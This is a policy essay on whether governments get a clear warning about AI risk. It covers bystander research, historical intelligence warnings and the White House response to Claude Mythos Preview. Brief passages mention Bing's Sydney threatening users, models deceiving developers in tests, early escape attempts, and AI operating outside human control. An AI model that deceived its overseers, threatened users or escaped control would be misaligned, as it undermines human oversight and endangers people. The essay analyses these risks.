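Real groups may be less sensitive to their exact make-up. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour reduced this sensitivity in these cascades. In the altered crowd, if one extra person acts on a whim, there are two rioters, which is enough for both people with a threshold of 2 to join, and the cascade continues. So an official who speaks out on impulse could partly substitute for an alarm. Over several years and many small incidents, this would happen many times.

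### Grace's reply

Grace (2021) answered Yudkowsky in *Beyond fire alarms*. She agrees with about half of his essay and doesn't predict an alarm for AGI. But she objects that fire alarms don't work as he describes, even for fires, and that people often deal with dangers without an alarm.

She cites a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment with an alarm also ringing. The person who was alone still jumped up to investigate, and those who sat with actors still stayed in the room. In another filmed test, people who heard a fire alarm mostly waited for someone to tell them what to do, then moved very quickly once a fire warden in a vest gave instructions. The evidence is thin, because the professor behind the rerun never wrote it up and much of the rest is anecdote. But it fits a common experience of ignoring alarms, and it suggests that authority explains much of what Yudkowsky attributes to common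 knowledge. Students leave a dormitory when the bell rings partly because they will get in trouble with the university if they stay. Whoever wrote that rule did so calmly and long beforehand, so nobody could accuse them of panicking.

Grace also questions whether embarrassment explains the original result. In a companion study, *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968), participants overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure. Some believed that only they could hear it, and others that one or four unseen people could too. Those who thought they were alone were much more likely to help and, on average, reacted in less than a third of the time. The other listeners couldn't see how anyone responded, so fear of looking foolish is a poor explanation. Darley and Latané thought that each person felt less responsible when others were present.

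That result is a problem for the fire-alarm theory because the participants who were slow to help believed that others knew about the emergency. If officials behave like them, common knowledge of a danger from AI could make each agency more confident that another agency was handling it. The remedy would be to make one office responsible, which no event can do by itself.

Grace describes concern ratcheting up gradually, rather than paralysis followed by an alarm. One person casually asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, another says yes, sounding slightly more worried, and somebody goes to look. Social pressure slows this process but doesn't stop it. Her examples include the ozone hole and research on recombinant DNA (genes spliced together from different organisms). In the DNA case, a few worried scientists raised the alarm, and concern grew despite opposition from colleagues until it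 led to a conference on the risks. She treats these cases briefly, and they don't show that society usually reacts in time. She accepts that the process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge" of AI, and suspects that the moment for coordinated action will come too late.

So Yudkowsky and Grace disagree less about the likely outcome than about how it comes about. Yudkowsky expects people to remain about equally uncertain until very near the end, while Grace expects evidence and opinion to keep moving. If she is right, looking for the one event that wakes a government up is partly a mistake, because the event that gets the credit may only be the last in a series of gradual shifts. The White House in *AI 2027* fits her account better than his, because officials there grow more nervous for months before the October leak.

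She also draws a practical conclusion that Yudkowsky's essay leaves out, which is that people can build fire alarms. A government could choose a measurable test of AI capability, decide in advance what precaution would follow a given result, and give some authority the job of announcing the result. The test would need only enough prior agreement for officials to be able to say they were following the rule, even if it didn't settle when AGI will arrive.

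### Jokes, bugs and false alarms

Gwern was responding to Sydney, the persona of the Bing chatbot that Microsoft released in early 2023, with the remark that a warning shot is a conclusion and not an observation. Sydney threatened to kill users or report them to the police. Because it obviously could do neither, people found the threats funny, shared them as memes and set them to music. Gwern compares this to a small child coldly announcing that he will kill you. An AI too weak to do harm will tend to look ridiculous when it tries, so people will find it easiest to laugh at the warnings that arrive early enough to be useful.

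Patching can make the evidence more ambiguous. Once a developer has trained a model not to show a worrying behaviour in normal use, a researcher may need such elaborate prompting to show that it remains that sceptics will say the prompting created it. The close calls of the Cold War are just as ambiguous, since they can be read as evidence that a nuclear war could easily have started or that the safeguards worked every time. Investigators of industrial accidents regularly find a series of earlier faults that staff had come to accept because nothing bad had followed.

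*Bing chat is the AI fire alarm*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, treated Sydney as a warning rather than a joke. It argued partly from how capable the chatbot was and how much money Microsoft could make by challenging Google in search. Gwern saw the same chatbot as a demonstration that alarms don't work. If people needed a post to tell them that Sydney was a fire alarm, then Sydney hadn't produced common knowledge.

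Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a related problem in *The Lemoine Effect*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The effect is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. They argue that the most easily alarmed person raises every alarm about AI too early, when others are right to dismiss it because the technology is still weak. Once the technology improves, the subject is hard to raise again because people remember it as silly. They think this has already begun to happen with deception and escape attempts, which researchers first saw in weak systems that posed no threat.

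This seems plausible as a tendency but is far too strong as a law about "all alarms". The If Anyone Builds It supplement supports the claim with one memorable case and a list of incidents that it argues deserved more attention. The ratchet works in the opposite direction, because if the first person to worry makes it less embarrassing to be the second, an early alarm helps later ones even when it is wrong. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether people remember the early warning as false or as premature. The recombinant DNA scientists faced opposition from the start and still got their conference.

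The supplement is also less absolute than the 2017 essay. Another of its pages, *Will there be warning shots?*, answers "Maybe". Yudkowsky hasn't necessarily changed his mind, since a small disaster that frightens people is different from an agreed sign that AGI is near. The difference matters for officials because they may act on such a disaster without ever getting an agreed sign.

### Ranks, secrets and leaders

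The students in the smoke experiment were equals, none of them had the job of watching for fires, and they could have left the room with almost no trouble. Officials differ on all three points. An intelligence analyst who reports a dangerous model is doing their job, so embarrassment and the hope that someone else will speak should hold them back less. But the measures under discussion may cost an industry billions, and an official who fully understands the warning can still oppose them for that reason.

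Rank makes the largest difference. Everyone in Granovetter's square counts equally, but an official deciding whether to speak will give a president far more weight than other people. A president who calls AI an emergency can meet the thresholds of most of the executive branch in an afternoon, much as the fire warden emptied the building. The president can reach that view on evidence that would never persuade a panel of experts. Yudkowsky's argument therefore doesn't rule out a wake-up moment in which the leader's own statement serves as the signal.

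The same arrangement can keep a government from acting. A leader who looks unworried discourages others from raising the alarm, as the confederates did in the smoke experiment, where only one student in ten spoke up beside them. Unlike the confederates, a leader can also end people's careers. In a hierarchy, changing the government's stance depends on persuading one person rather than a crowd. This may make a sudden change more likely, but it also makes the change harder to forecast, because so much depends on what that person happens to see and believe.

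Secrecy also helps with one part of the problem. Grace suggests that people admit worries more readily in small rooms, such as a closed briefing, where they can try an idea on one colleague before risking it in front of fifty. But a closed briefing can't show anyone outside that it is safe to act, so it suits an executive order much better than a law or a treaty. In a legislature, no single person can satisfy everyone's threshold, and a president's alarm may even raise the thresholds of the other party. Grace notes that concern about a danger often becomes a badge of one political side. Members of that side can then voice it freely, but agreeing becomes more embarrassing for their opponents.

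The argument's force also depends on what the signal is supposed to show. Yudkowsky was writing about signs that AGI is near, which can only be read with a forecast. The officials in *AI 2027* who watch Agent-2 in February 2027 are impressed by its hacking, and a break-in to a well-defended network is clear evidence of that ability however many years away AGI may be. The argument has little force against demonstrations of that kind, but much more against evidence that a model is deceiving its developers, which so far comes mostly from contrived tests that the developers have an incentive to play down. I therefore expect officials to wake up to AI as a weapon well before they wake up to it as something people might lose control of.

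An unclear signal can still change policy if someone in office is ready to use it. The If Anyone Builds It supplement gives the example of the September 11, 2001 attacks, after which the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that prepared politicians could similarly use a minor disaster, caused by a fairly stupid AI, to ban superintelligence. Politicians who want to build it faster could also use the disaster to make their case.

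The law of continued failure is a better reason to expect bad measures than to expect none. An unprepared government may still act quickly and spend a great deal without addressing the most relevant problem, as happened with laboratory safety after Covid-19, according to the supplement.

### What would count against the argument

Some events could look like counterexamples to Yudkowsky's prediction without contradicting it. He said there might be a general panic about AI, but expected it to start from something like a Hollywood film and to concern relatively trivial dangers. He also made an exception for a running AGI, which gets harder to apply as models improve, because people can disagree about whether a given model is already an AGI. Testing the argument would require defining these terms before the event.

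The most direct test would be to ask officials what they think about AI and what they think most of their colleagues think, then repeat both questions after a major event. A fire alarm should sharply change the second answer, even if the first hardly changes. Yudkowsky would be wrong if, within a few weeks, officials from rival parties and agencies all came to expect agreement while there was still time to act. He would also be wrong if prominent sceptics named a criterion in advance, announced that a model had met it, and persuaded most of their colleagues years before AGI.

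A government could provide another kind of counterexample by building an alarm. It would name a test result and a precaution beforehand, then take the precaution when a model reached that result, without reopening the argument. If officials mocked a warning and later accepted it on better evidence, that would disprove the strong version of the Lemoine effect. Several such cases would suggest that ridicule wears off.

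A president's order after a private demonstration would show that a government can act without a fire alarm. That would make the absence of one less important, but it wouldn't prove that one exists. The same distinction applies to the White House's reaction in 2026 to Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The reaction would suggest a fire alarm if officials across the government came to expect the same response from one another, but not if a few people at the top simply made up their minds.

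## Secret briefings: how a warning reaches a leader and when it is believed

Scenario writers like private briefings because they need only a few characters. In *AI 2027*, for example, OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to security officials. A White House briefing about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was a real-life counterpart.

A warning goes through more steps to reach a leader than most stories show. The evidence usually starts with a scientist or analyst who has no access to the leader, so someone with access has to agree to deliver it. Advisers can support the message during the briefing or undermine it after the messenger leaves. The warning also competes with the leader's other business that week, and the messenger has to ask for something the leader can grant. A further complication with AI is that most of the evidence is held by companies that profit from a reputation for powerful models.

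### Why leaders hear a warning and do nothing

Most research on this path concerns surprise attacks. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) examines how Japan could surprise the United States when US officials were reading Japan's coded diplomatic messages. Wohlstetter calls evidence that points to the real danger "signals" and the mass of evidence that points elsewhere "noise". In September 1941 Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report which ships were in which part of Pearl Harbor. The request is an obvious signal in hindsight, but at the time officials also had requests for shipping news from other ports and good evidence of an attack in South-East Asia, which did take place. Wohlstetter worked largely from the record of the congressional investigation, which shows that officials had too much material rather than too little. Collecting more would have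 added noise along with any new signals.

Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, puts more of the blame on leaders. He argues that they often dismiss correct estimates, so reorganising the intelligence agencies can't prevent failure. Lack of time is part of the problem. While briefly a junior member of the National Security Council staff, Betts never managed to read all the analyses relevant to his own work, and a president has far less time per subject.

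Leaders also have decent reasons to discount warnings. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950. Year after year, worriers told him war was coming, and he always denied it. He was wrong only twice, about the two world wars. If he heard one such prediction a year, he was right about 96% of the time.

A false alarm can also discredit the person who raised it. In May 1973 Israel's military command thought an Arab attack was more likely than it did in October, when the attack came. After being wrong in May, the chief of staff, David Elazar, complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, and he failed to persuade his colleagues when he was right in October. This resembles the Lemoine effect, but here the person who lost credibility commanded the army, and the effect appeared within five months. Betts got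 the detail about Elazar from another scholar in a personal communication, so it is suggestive rather than well documented.

A successful warning can look like a false one, because the attacker may call off the attack if the target is ready.

It is also unclear what kind of evidence a leader should trust. A US Senate committee blamed the intelligence failure over Cyprus in 1974 partly on leaders who focused on the latest raw reports and neglected considered analysis. Officials made the opposite mistake in October 1973, when they disregarded raw signs of war because analysts had judged war unlikely in their finished reports. So a live demonstration of a model isn't necessarily a better or worse guide for a president than a written assessment.

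A common remedy is to have experts argue opposing cases in front of the leader. Betts doubts that this helps much, because a leader who isn't an expert struggles to judge between experts who disagree, and the procedure strengthens bad arguments as well as good ones. A president listening to a safety researcher and a technology investor would have the same difficulty.

### Specific warnings and receptive leaders

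Betts calls intelligence failures inevitable, but famous failures are a biased sample. Erik Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) compares failures such as Pearl Harbor with successes such as the Battle of Midway six months later. Dahl concludes that a warning works when it is specific and the leader who gets it is receptive. Even when accurate, general warnings that an enemy is dangerous rarely lead to action.

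The Battle of Midway shows both conditions. Codebreakers in Hawaii believed that Japan would attack a place it called "AF", and that AF was Midway. Some analysts in Washington disagreed. The codebreakers had Midway's garrison announce by uncoded radio that its water plant had broken down, and an intercepted Japanese message soon reported that AF was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who already trusted his codebreakers, had a place and an approximate date, and he positioned his carriers to meet the attack.

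But receptiveness is a useful explanation only if it is measured beforehand, for example by whether the leader already believed in the threat or had trusted the same source in the past. If the only sign that a leader was receptive is that the leader acted, the theory can't be proved wrong.

In *Warning about War* (2020), Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto object to blaming unreceptive leaders when warnings fail. They treat a warning as an attempt at persuasion, which can fail because of the warner as easily as the listener. They compared how several governments and international organisations handled warnings about conflicts such as Rwanda in 1994, asking separately whether officials noticed a warning, believed it and gave it priority. They give much weight to the relationship between source and recipient and to the political setting, which the warner can't control but can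 take into account.

AI warnings seem to face a serious handicap, because the people with the best evidence run the companies. In June 2025 an AI policy adviser told Yudkowsky and Soares that members of Congress, with some important exceptions, generally didn't seem to believe AI companies that said they were working on superintelligence, according to *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, another page of their book's supplement. This is one unnamed person's impression, and it is now old. But a legislator who has heard many sales pitches from a company has good reason to doubt it, and may hear its warning as another pitch. A government's own testers would have less to gain from exaggerating.

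Dahl's point about specificity is another reason to expect officials to wake up to AI as a weapon before they wake up to the risk of losing control of it. A report that a model broke into twelve named networks last week gives them something to check and someone to call, unlike a forecast about losing control.

### From Einstein's letter to the Manhattan Project

The best-known private warning about a new technology reached Franklin Roosevelt in October 1939. The physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi were working on nuclear chain reactions in New York. Fermi had described the possibilities to US Navy officers that March and got little more than polite interest. Szilard went to Albert Einstein, who had not thought of a bomb until his visitors explained it. The scientists still needed someone who could reach the president, and an economist friend, Gustav Stolper, suggested Alexander Sachs,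 according to *Einstein–Szilárd letter* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

Sachs delivered the letter 70 days after its date, and accounts differ on why. *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt*, on the National Archives' teaching site DocsTeach, blames the outbreak of war. War broke out on 1 September, so it can explain at most the last 40 days. According to the Library of Congress (2020), Sachs feared that the letter might go unread or be misunderstood, and held it until he could get a meeting. OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy, points to Roosevelt's preoccupation with Europe. Szilard and his colleagues took the silence as proof that the president didn't care, although he had probably not yet seen the letter.

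Sachs's caution seems to have worked. On 11 October he read the letter aloud and added his own comments about the danger of such research in German hands. Roosevelt told his military aide, General Edwin Watson, "This requires action", according to the FDR Presidential Library's *Found in the Archives* (2011). Eight days later Roosevelt wrote to Einstein that he had convened a board of the head of the Bureau of Standards and representatives of the Army and Navy (*President Roosevelt’s response to Dr. Einstein*, 1939).

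| Date | Step | Days since the letter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 1939 | Date of Einstein's letter | 0 |
| 11 October 1939 | Sachs briefs Roosevelt | 70 |
| 19 October 1939 | Roosevelt writes that he has set up a board | 78 |
| 1 November 1939 | The board recommends buying uranium oxide and paying for experiments | 91 |
| February 1940 | The first $6,000 arrives | About 200 |
| 25 April 1940 | Einstein asks for faster and larger work | 267 |
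| 15 July 1941 | Britain's MAUD Committee approves its report | 713 |
| 9 October 1941 | Roosevelt approves a much larger research effort | 799 |
| 17 June 1942 | Roosevelt approves construction under the Army | 1,050 |
| 13 August 1942 | The Army establishes the Manhattan Engineer District | 1,107 |

Convincing the president took one meeting, but almost two years passed before he approved a serious effort. His own reply took only eight days, and most of the delay came between the first board and the second decision.

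The letter explains some of the delay, because it asked for little. Einstein (1939), in *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, suggested that the president appoint someone he trusted, perhaps unofficially, to keep in touch with the physicists. This person would keep departments informed, look after the supply of uranium ore, and help raise private money if the laboratories needed it. A board and $6,000 roughly met this request. By April 1940 Einstein was pressing for work "with greater speed and on a larger scale", in a letter that Hypertextbook reproduces in part.

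The science was also unfinished. In August 1939 Einstein thought a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft and might have to arrive by boat. In March 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a small quantity of the rare isotope uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. Britain set up the MAUD Committee to check. Its report of July 1941 gave leaders figures to act on that nobody had in 1939. It concluded that about 25 pounds of the material could explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, and that a bomb could be ready by the end of 1943.

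Some of the time was wasted. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American committee, received British papers and locked them in his safe without showing them to his members. The Australian physicist Mark Oliphant discovered this on a visit in August 1941 and began lobbying American scientists directly. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, received the official MAUD report on 3 October and saw Roosevelt six days later. Only 86 days passed between the final report and the president's approval, so locking the papers away can't account for most of the two years. But a more energetic committee might have reached the British result by itself.

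Roosevelt was receptive on both occasions, so the case fits Dahl's view that a receptive leader also needs a specific warning. It doesn't prove that view, because other circumstances had changed. By October 1941 France had fallen and the United States was close to war, which would have made any weapon more attractive. Bush also had an organisation ready to spend the money, which Sachs did not. Bush kept returning for further approvals, and in December 1942 Roosevelt authorised a programme for which Bush's latest report itemised about $500 million, more than 80,000 times the first grant.

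The Nuclear Museum considers the Einstein–Szilard letter vital to the American bomb programme, though it acknowledges other pressures such as Britain's MAUD report. The British work began separately and supplied the evidence behind the decision to build a bomb. The main fear behind the letter was mistaken, since Germany never came close to a bomb. By 1945 Szilard was drafting a petition because he feared how the United States would use its own. Roosevelt's quick belief therefore shows a leader waking up to a warning, but it is a poor example of how to judge one.

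### A question about a film

The film *WarGames* alerted Ronald Reagan to the problem of computer security. In it, a teenager breaks into the computers of the US air defence command and nearly starts a nuclear war. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies* recounts what happened, partly through extracts from Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*. Reagan saw the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, at a screening arranged by one of its writers, Lawrence Lasker, who had known the Reagans since childhood. Four days later Reagan described the plot to officials and members of Congress and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. Vessey returned a week later and told him, "the problem is much worse than you think".

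The evidence had been available for years. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had repeatedly warned the Pentagon about intruders, without effect. He then advised the film's writers, who wanted to know whether their plot was possible. Officials can ignore a scientist's memo more easily than a president's question, which somebody has to answer.

The directive came on 17 September 1984, a little over 15 months after the question. Kaplan describes an unbroken chain of memos and working groups from the question to the directive, but the documents suggest a less direct link. A CIA routing slip dated 7 September 1983, filed with a draft of the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), describes a small group that was rewriting a 1977 directive on telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, with a draft the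 National Security Agency (NSA) had prepared. The slip doesn't mention the film or the president's question, but it calls the inclusion of computers a significant change and the NSA's new role controversial. An NSA memo quoted in EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987* says the agency "engineered" the directive.

Reagan's question probably helped bring about the directive, but the NSA had its own reasons for wanting it. Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who supplied Vessey's alarming answer, had worked at the NSA, and Kaplan writes that Latham also took charge of drafting the directive. People who tell a leader how bad a problem is may also gain authority from the solution.

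Again, agreement between departments took almost all the time. Reagan had his answer in a week, but the review of the directive took nearly a year, according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987). The directive created a committee of 22 voting members, 12 of them from defence and intelligence agencies, and made the NSA's director the national manager for the policy. MEL Magazine writes that this committee never formed, but its chairman, Latham, testified to Congress in 1985 and 1987.

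Congress disliked the policy, which the White House had made without it. Representative Jack Brooks called it "an unprecedented expansion of the military's influence into our society", as Physics Today reported. A follow-up order of October 1986, which created a category of "sensitive but unclassified" information, lasted less than five months before a new national security adviser withdrew it. Congress overruled the most contested part of the original arrangement after just over three years. The U.S. Congress' *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988), which became law on 8 January 1988, gave security standards for civilian systems to the National Bureau of Standards, with the NSA as a technical adviser. The president signed a revised directive on 5 July 1990, according to the National Security Council (1992).

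It may not have made computers much safer in the meantime. In 1985 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed 25 systems in 17 civilian agencies and found every one vulnerable. Two years later the office looked at nine systems under development and found that none of the agencies had treated security as a basic requirement.

The film separately affected Congress, where committees watched clips from it while considering the first federal law against computer crime, which passed in October 1984. Legislators didn't need Vessey's private answer, because they and their voters could see the film themselves.

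### What security officials in 2026 already believe

Both presidents believed their warnings quickly. Whether today's officials would believe a warning about AI as quickly depends partly on what they already think. The AI Risk Barometer, a survey of national security professionals, offers some evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, ran it from 30 April to 15 July 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 of the 350 people invited. Of the respondents, 87% had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' experience.

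The survey's sample is not representative. The team recruited through its own professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. More than 93% of participants had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The funder, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns against the development of superintelligence. The survey is weak evidence about ordinary officials who rarely think about AI, but better evidence about the specialists who might sit beside a leader during a briefing.

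These specialists' median date for AGI was 2032. When asked whether reliable warning signs would come first, 39% were confident and 39% sceptical, and only 5% were very confident. They gave a median chance of 33% that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years, but the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75%.

That spread matters for a briefing, because the same evidence would leave these people in different places. Bayes' rule gives the effect on someone who updates consistently:

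odds after the briefing = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the danger is real than if it isn't. Suppose a briefing has a ratio of 5, which is fairly strong evidence. An adviser who initially puts the chance that the danger is real at 15% should raise it to about 47%, while one who starts at 75% should end at about 94%. Both would have updated correctly, but they could still give the president opposite advice.

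The answers also suggest that these specialists worry more about AI as a weapon than about losing control of it. When asked to name the three greatest AI threats to national security, 72% included misuse by adversaries and 39% included people gradually ceding agency to AI. Among the 42 respondents who answered the cybersecurity questions, 92% thought that current AI agents could find software vulnerabilities by themselves. A demonstration of that ability would confirm what most of them already believed, though it might still shock a president.

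Disbelief doesn't seem to be the main obstacle in this group. Of the 56 people who estimated both the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 and the highest risk society should accept, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their limit, and another 16% put it in the same range. When respondents named the largest gaps in defending against AI threats, the most common answer was speed of response, chosen by 59%. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still."

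In their written answers, respondents complained that no framework, threshold or process exists for turning a sign of lost control into a decision. Roosevelt had no such process either in October 1939, when the warning convinced him but he handed the matter to a committee with no plan. Some respondents also complained that the government can't test AI systems independently and relies on industry for expertise. An official who received an alarming briefing from one AI company might therefore have to ask another company whether it was accurate.

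## A capability demonstration: Claude Mythos Preview and the White House

In spring 2026 Anthropic told US officials about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. This is the closest real case of a capability demonstration changing a government's stance. The administration had seemed unlikely to be receptive, because it had spent more than a year removing rules on AI.

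On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the previous administration's order on AI safety testing. Weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, by a columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, notes that the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised that its standards would no longer limit innovators.

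On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework for AI legislation. According to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*, it aimed to give US companies largely free rein so that they would stay ahead of Chinese rivals, but it also said that agencies should have the technical capacity to understand frontier models, the most capable models of the day. The article doesn't suggest that officials planned to review models before release.

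### What Anthropic showed

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 18 days later, on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Mythos also chained several flaws in the Linux kernel to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

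The company said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so they could fix their systems before similar models spread.

This warning was unusually specific. The maintainers of the three programs had already patched the flaws, so a doubtful official could ask them. For unfixed flaws, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, short codes that would later let it prove what it had known without revealing it now. But Anthropic was describing its own product, and few outsiders could test the claims as a whole. GZERO Media reported that about two weeks after the announcement, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, still had no access to the model.

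### When the alarm began

An unnamed official told Politico that some officials had known about Mythos since February, according to The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump's Sudden U-Turn*. If so, part of the government already knew about Mythos when the White House published its hands-off framework. Either the officials who knew were not yet worried, or they were not the ones writing the policy.

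The Treasury's reaction has the clearest date. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of some of the largest US banks at the Treasury on Tuesday 7 April, the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). They called the meeting at short notice to get the banks to prepare for attacks using Mythos or similar models. Bloomberg revealed the meeting on 10 April, which GZERO Media mistakenly gives as the date of the meeting itself. Bessent seems to have acted on what he had learned privately, since the public had only just heard of the model.

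Vance's change is harder to tie to a single event. A White House briefing helped to alarm the vice president, according to *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report from May. He then held a call in April with the heads of the biggest AI companies and told them that models like Mythos could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, whose local governments could not defend them. Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross joined the call.

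Other reports describe a call on a different date. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), relaying CNBC, reports that Vance and Bessent questioned technology executives a week before the release, which would be around 31 March. CNBC's list of participants includes the heads of two security companies and leaves out Elon Musk, whom the Journal names. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* places the Journal's call in the same week as news that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos, and so after the release. There were probably two calls. If the CNBC date is right, Vance was asking questions before the public knew anything, and the private warning did more than the announcement to change the government's stance.

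In September, Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026) gave a more dramatic account, describing days of round-the-clock calls among senior officials. The article summarises a Wall Street Journal report and attributes the alarm to the preview and staged release of Mythos, not to a new emergency. The phrase "red flashing light" comes from one unnamed senior official looking back over several months. Evidence from April supports the general picture. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said on television on 10 April that there was "definitely a sense of urgency". The detail about round-the-clock calls rests on the Journal's anonymous sources alone.

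### From the first meetings to a cancelled ceremony

Once alarmed, officials had to deal with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow "all lawful use" of its models. On 17 April Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Both sides tried to keep the Pentagon dispute out of the conversation, according to Axios' *Scoop: Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026), and the Treasury was among the agencies that wanted to use Mythos. Axios' *Scoop: White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026) reported that by 29 April the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the designation.

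This was partly a change of view about a supplier. An agency can want a powerful hacking tool for itself without concluding that such tools need oversight. Evidence of a broader change appeared in early May, when officials discussed an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* described a White House preparing to become a gatekeeper, though some officials wanted only an early look at each model, not the power to block it. That same week, the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

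Hassett went furthest in public, comparing the expected process to the way the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. Allies of the administration objected at once. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which opposes most regulation of business, said such a process would upend the president's pro-growth policy. Some officials and congressional aides privately feared an overreaction, according to Ramkumar and colleagues. Wiles, who had helped to reopen talks with Anthropic, wrote on X that the administration would empower "America's great innovators, not bureaucracy".

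Bessent complained in private that Cairncross, whom the White House had chosen to lead the response, was not moving fast enough to protect infrastructure and the financial system, according to *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026). Both men thought the threat was urgent, which gave each a reason to want control of the response, and they disagreed about whose job it was. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Cairncross believed the Treasury had become too involved.

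The White House had set the signing for 21 May and invited leaders from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. It called the event off about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) traces the decision to a call that morning from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's AI adviser until March. Sacks passed on a worry from parts of the industry that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system and give China the lead. Trump told reporters that he had disliked "certain aspects" of the order and did not want to get in the way of the American lead.

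A senior White House official told Politico that all the companies had agreed to abide by the plan, which makes the lobbying strange. The official also said that Sacks had supported the plan before changing his mind. Perhaps some executives told the negotiators one thing and Sacks another, or perhaps Sacks spoke mainly for investors and smaller firms. More important for the wake-up moment, one conversation with the president undid several weeks of agreement among senior officials. According to the Journal report that Raw Story summarises, the reversal blindsided and angered both Wiles and Bessent, who then pressed Trump to sign a reduced version.

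### What the June order does

Trump signed the White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June, 12 days after the cancelled ceremony and 56 days after the Mythos announcement. Much of it requires the government to protect its own computers. Within 30 days, the Department of Homeland Security had to issue directives for defending civilian networks, and the Treasury had to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. The order also directs prosecutors to prioritize crimes committed by hacking with AI.

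The part about new models has three stages. The government develops classified tests of hacking ability and decides what level makes a model a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director then determines which models reach that level. Finally, a developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The agencies had 60 days to set this up.

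A developer can decline at every stage. The order names no penalty, and it states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. Everything in the order also depends on available appropriations. The budget office is only told to look in existing programmes for funding that could go to grants for developing AI tools that detect vulnerabilities.

The tests cover only hacking. A model that deceived its developers or helped amateurs make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also very good at hacking. Officials had seen a demonstration of hacking and wrote an order about hacking, as one would expect if people respond to the specific thing they have seen.

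Analysts disagreed about how much had changed. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, said Mythos had "done very little to change the overall approach of the administration". It found the order largely similar to a leaked draft of the May version, except that the access period had fallen from 90 days to 30. The big developers already had testing agreements with CAISI, so in practice the order mostly extended those agreements to more agencies. The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026) called Mythos a wake-up call and saw a small but meaningful shift, because the White House now accepted that government had some role in making AI secure.

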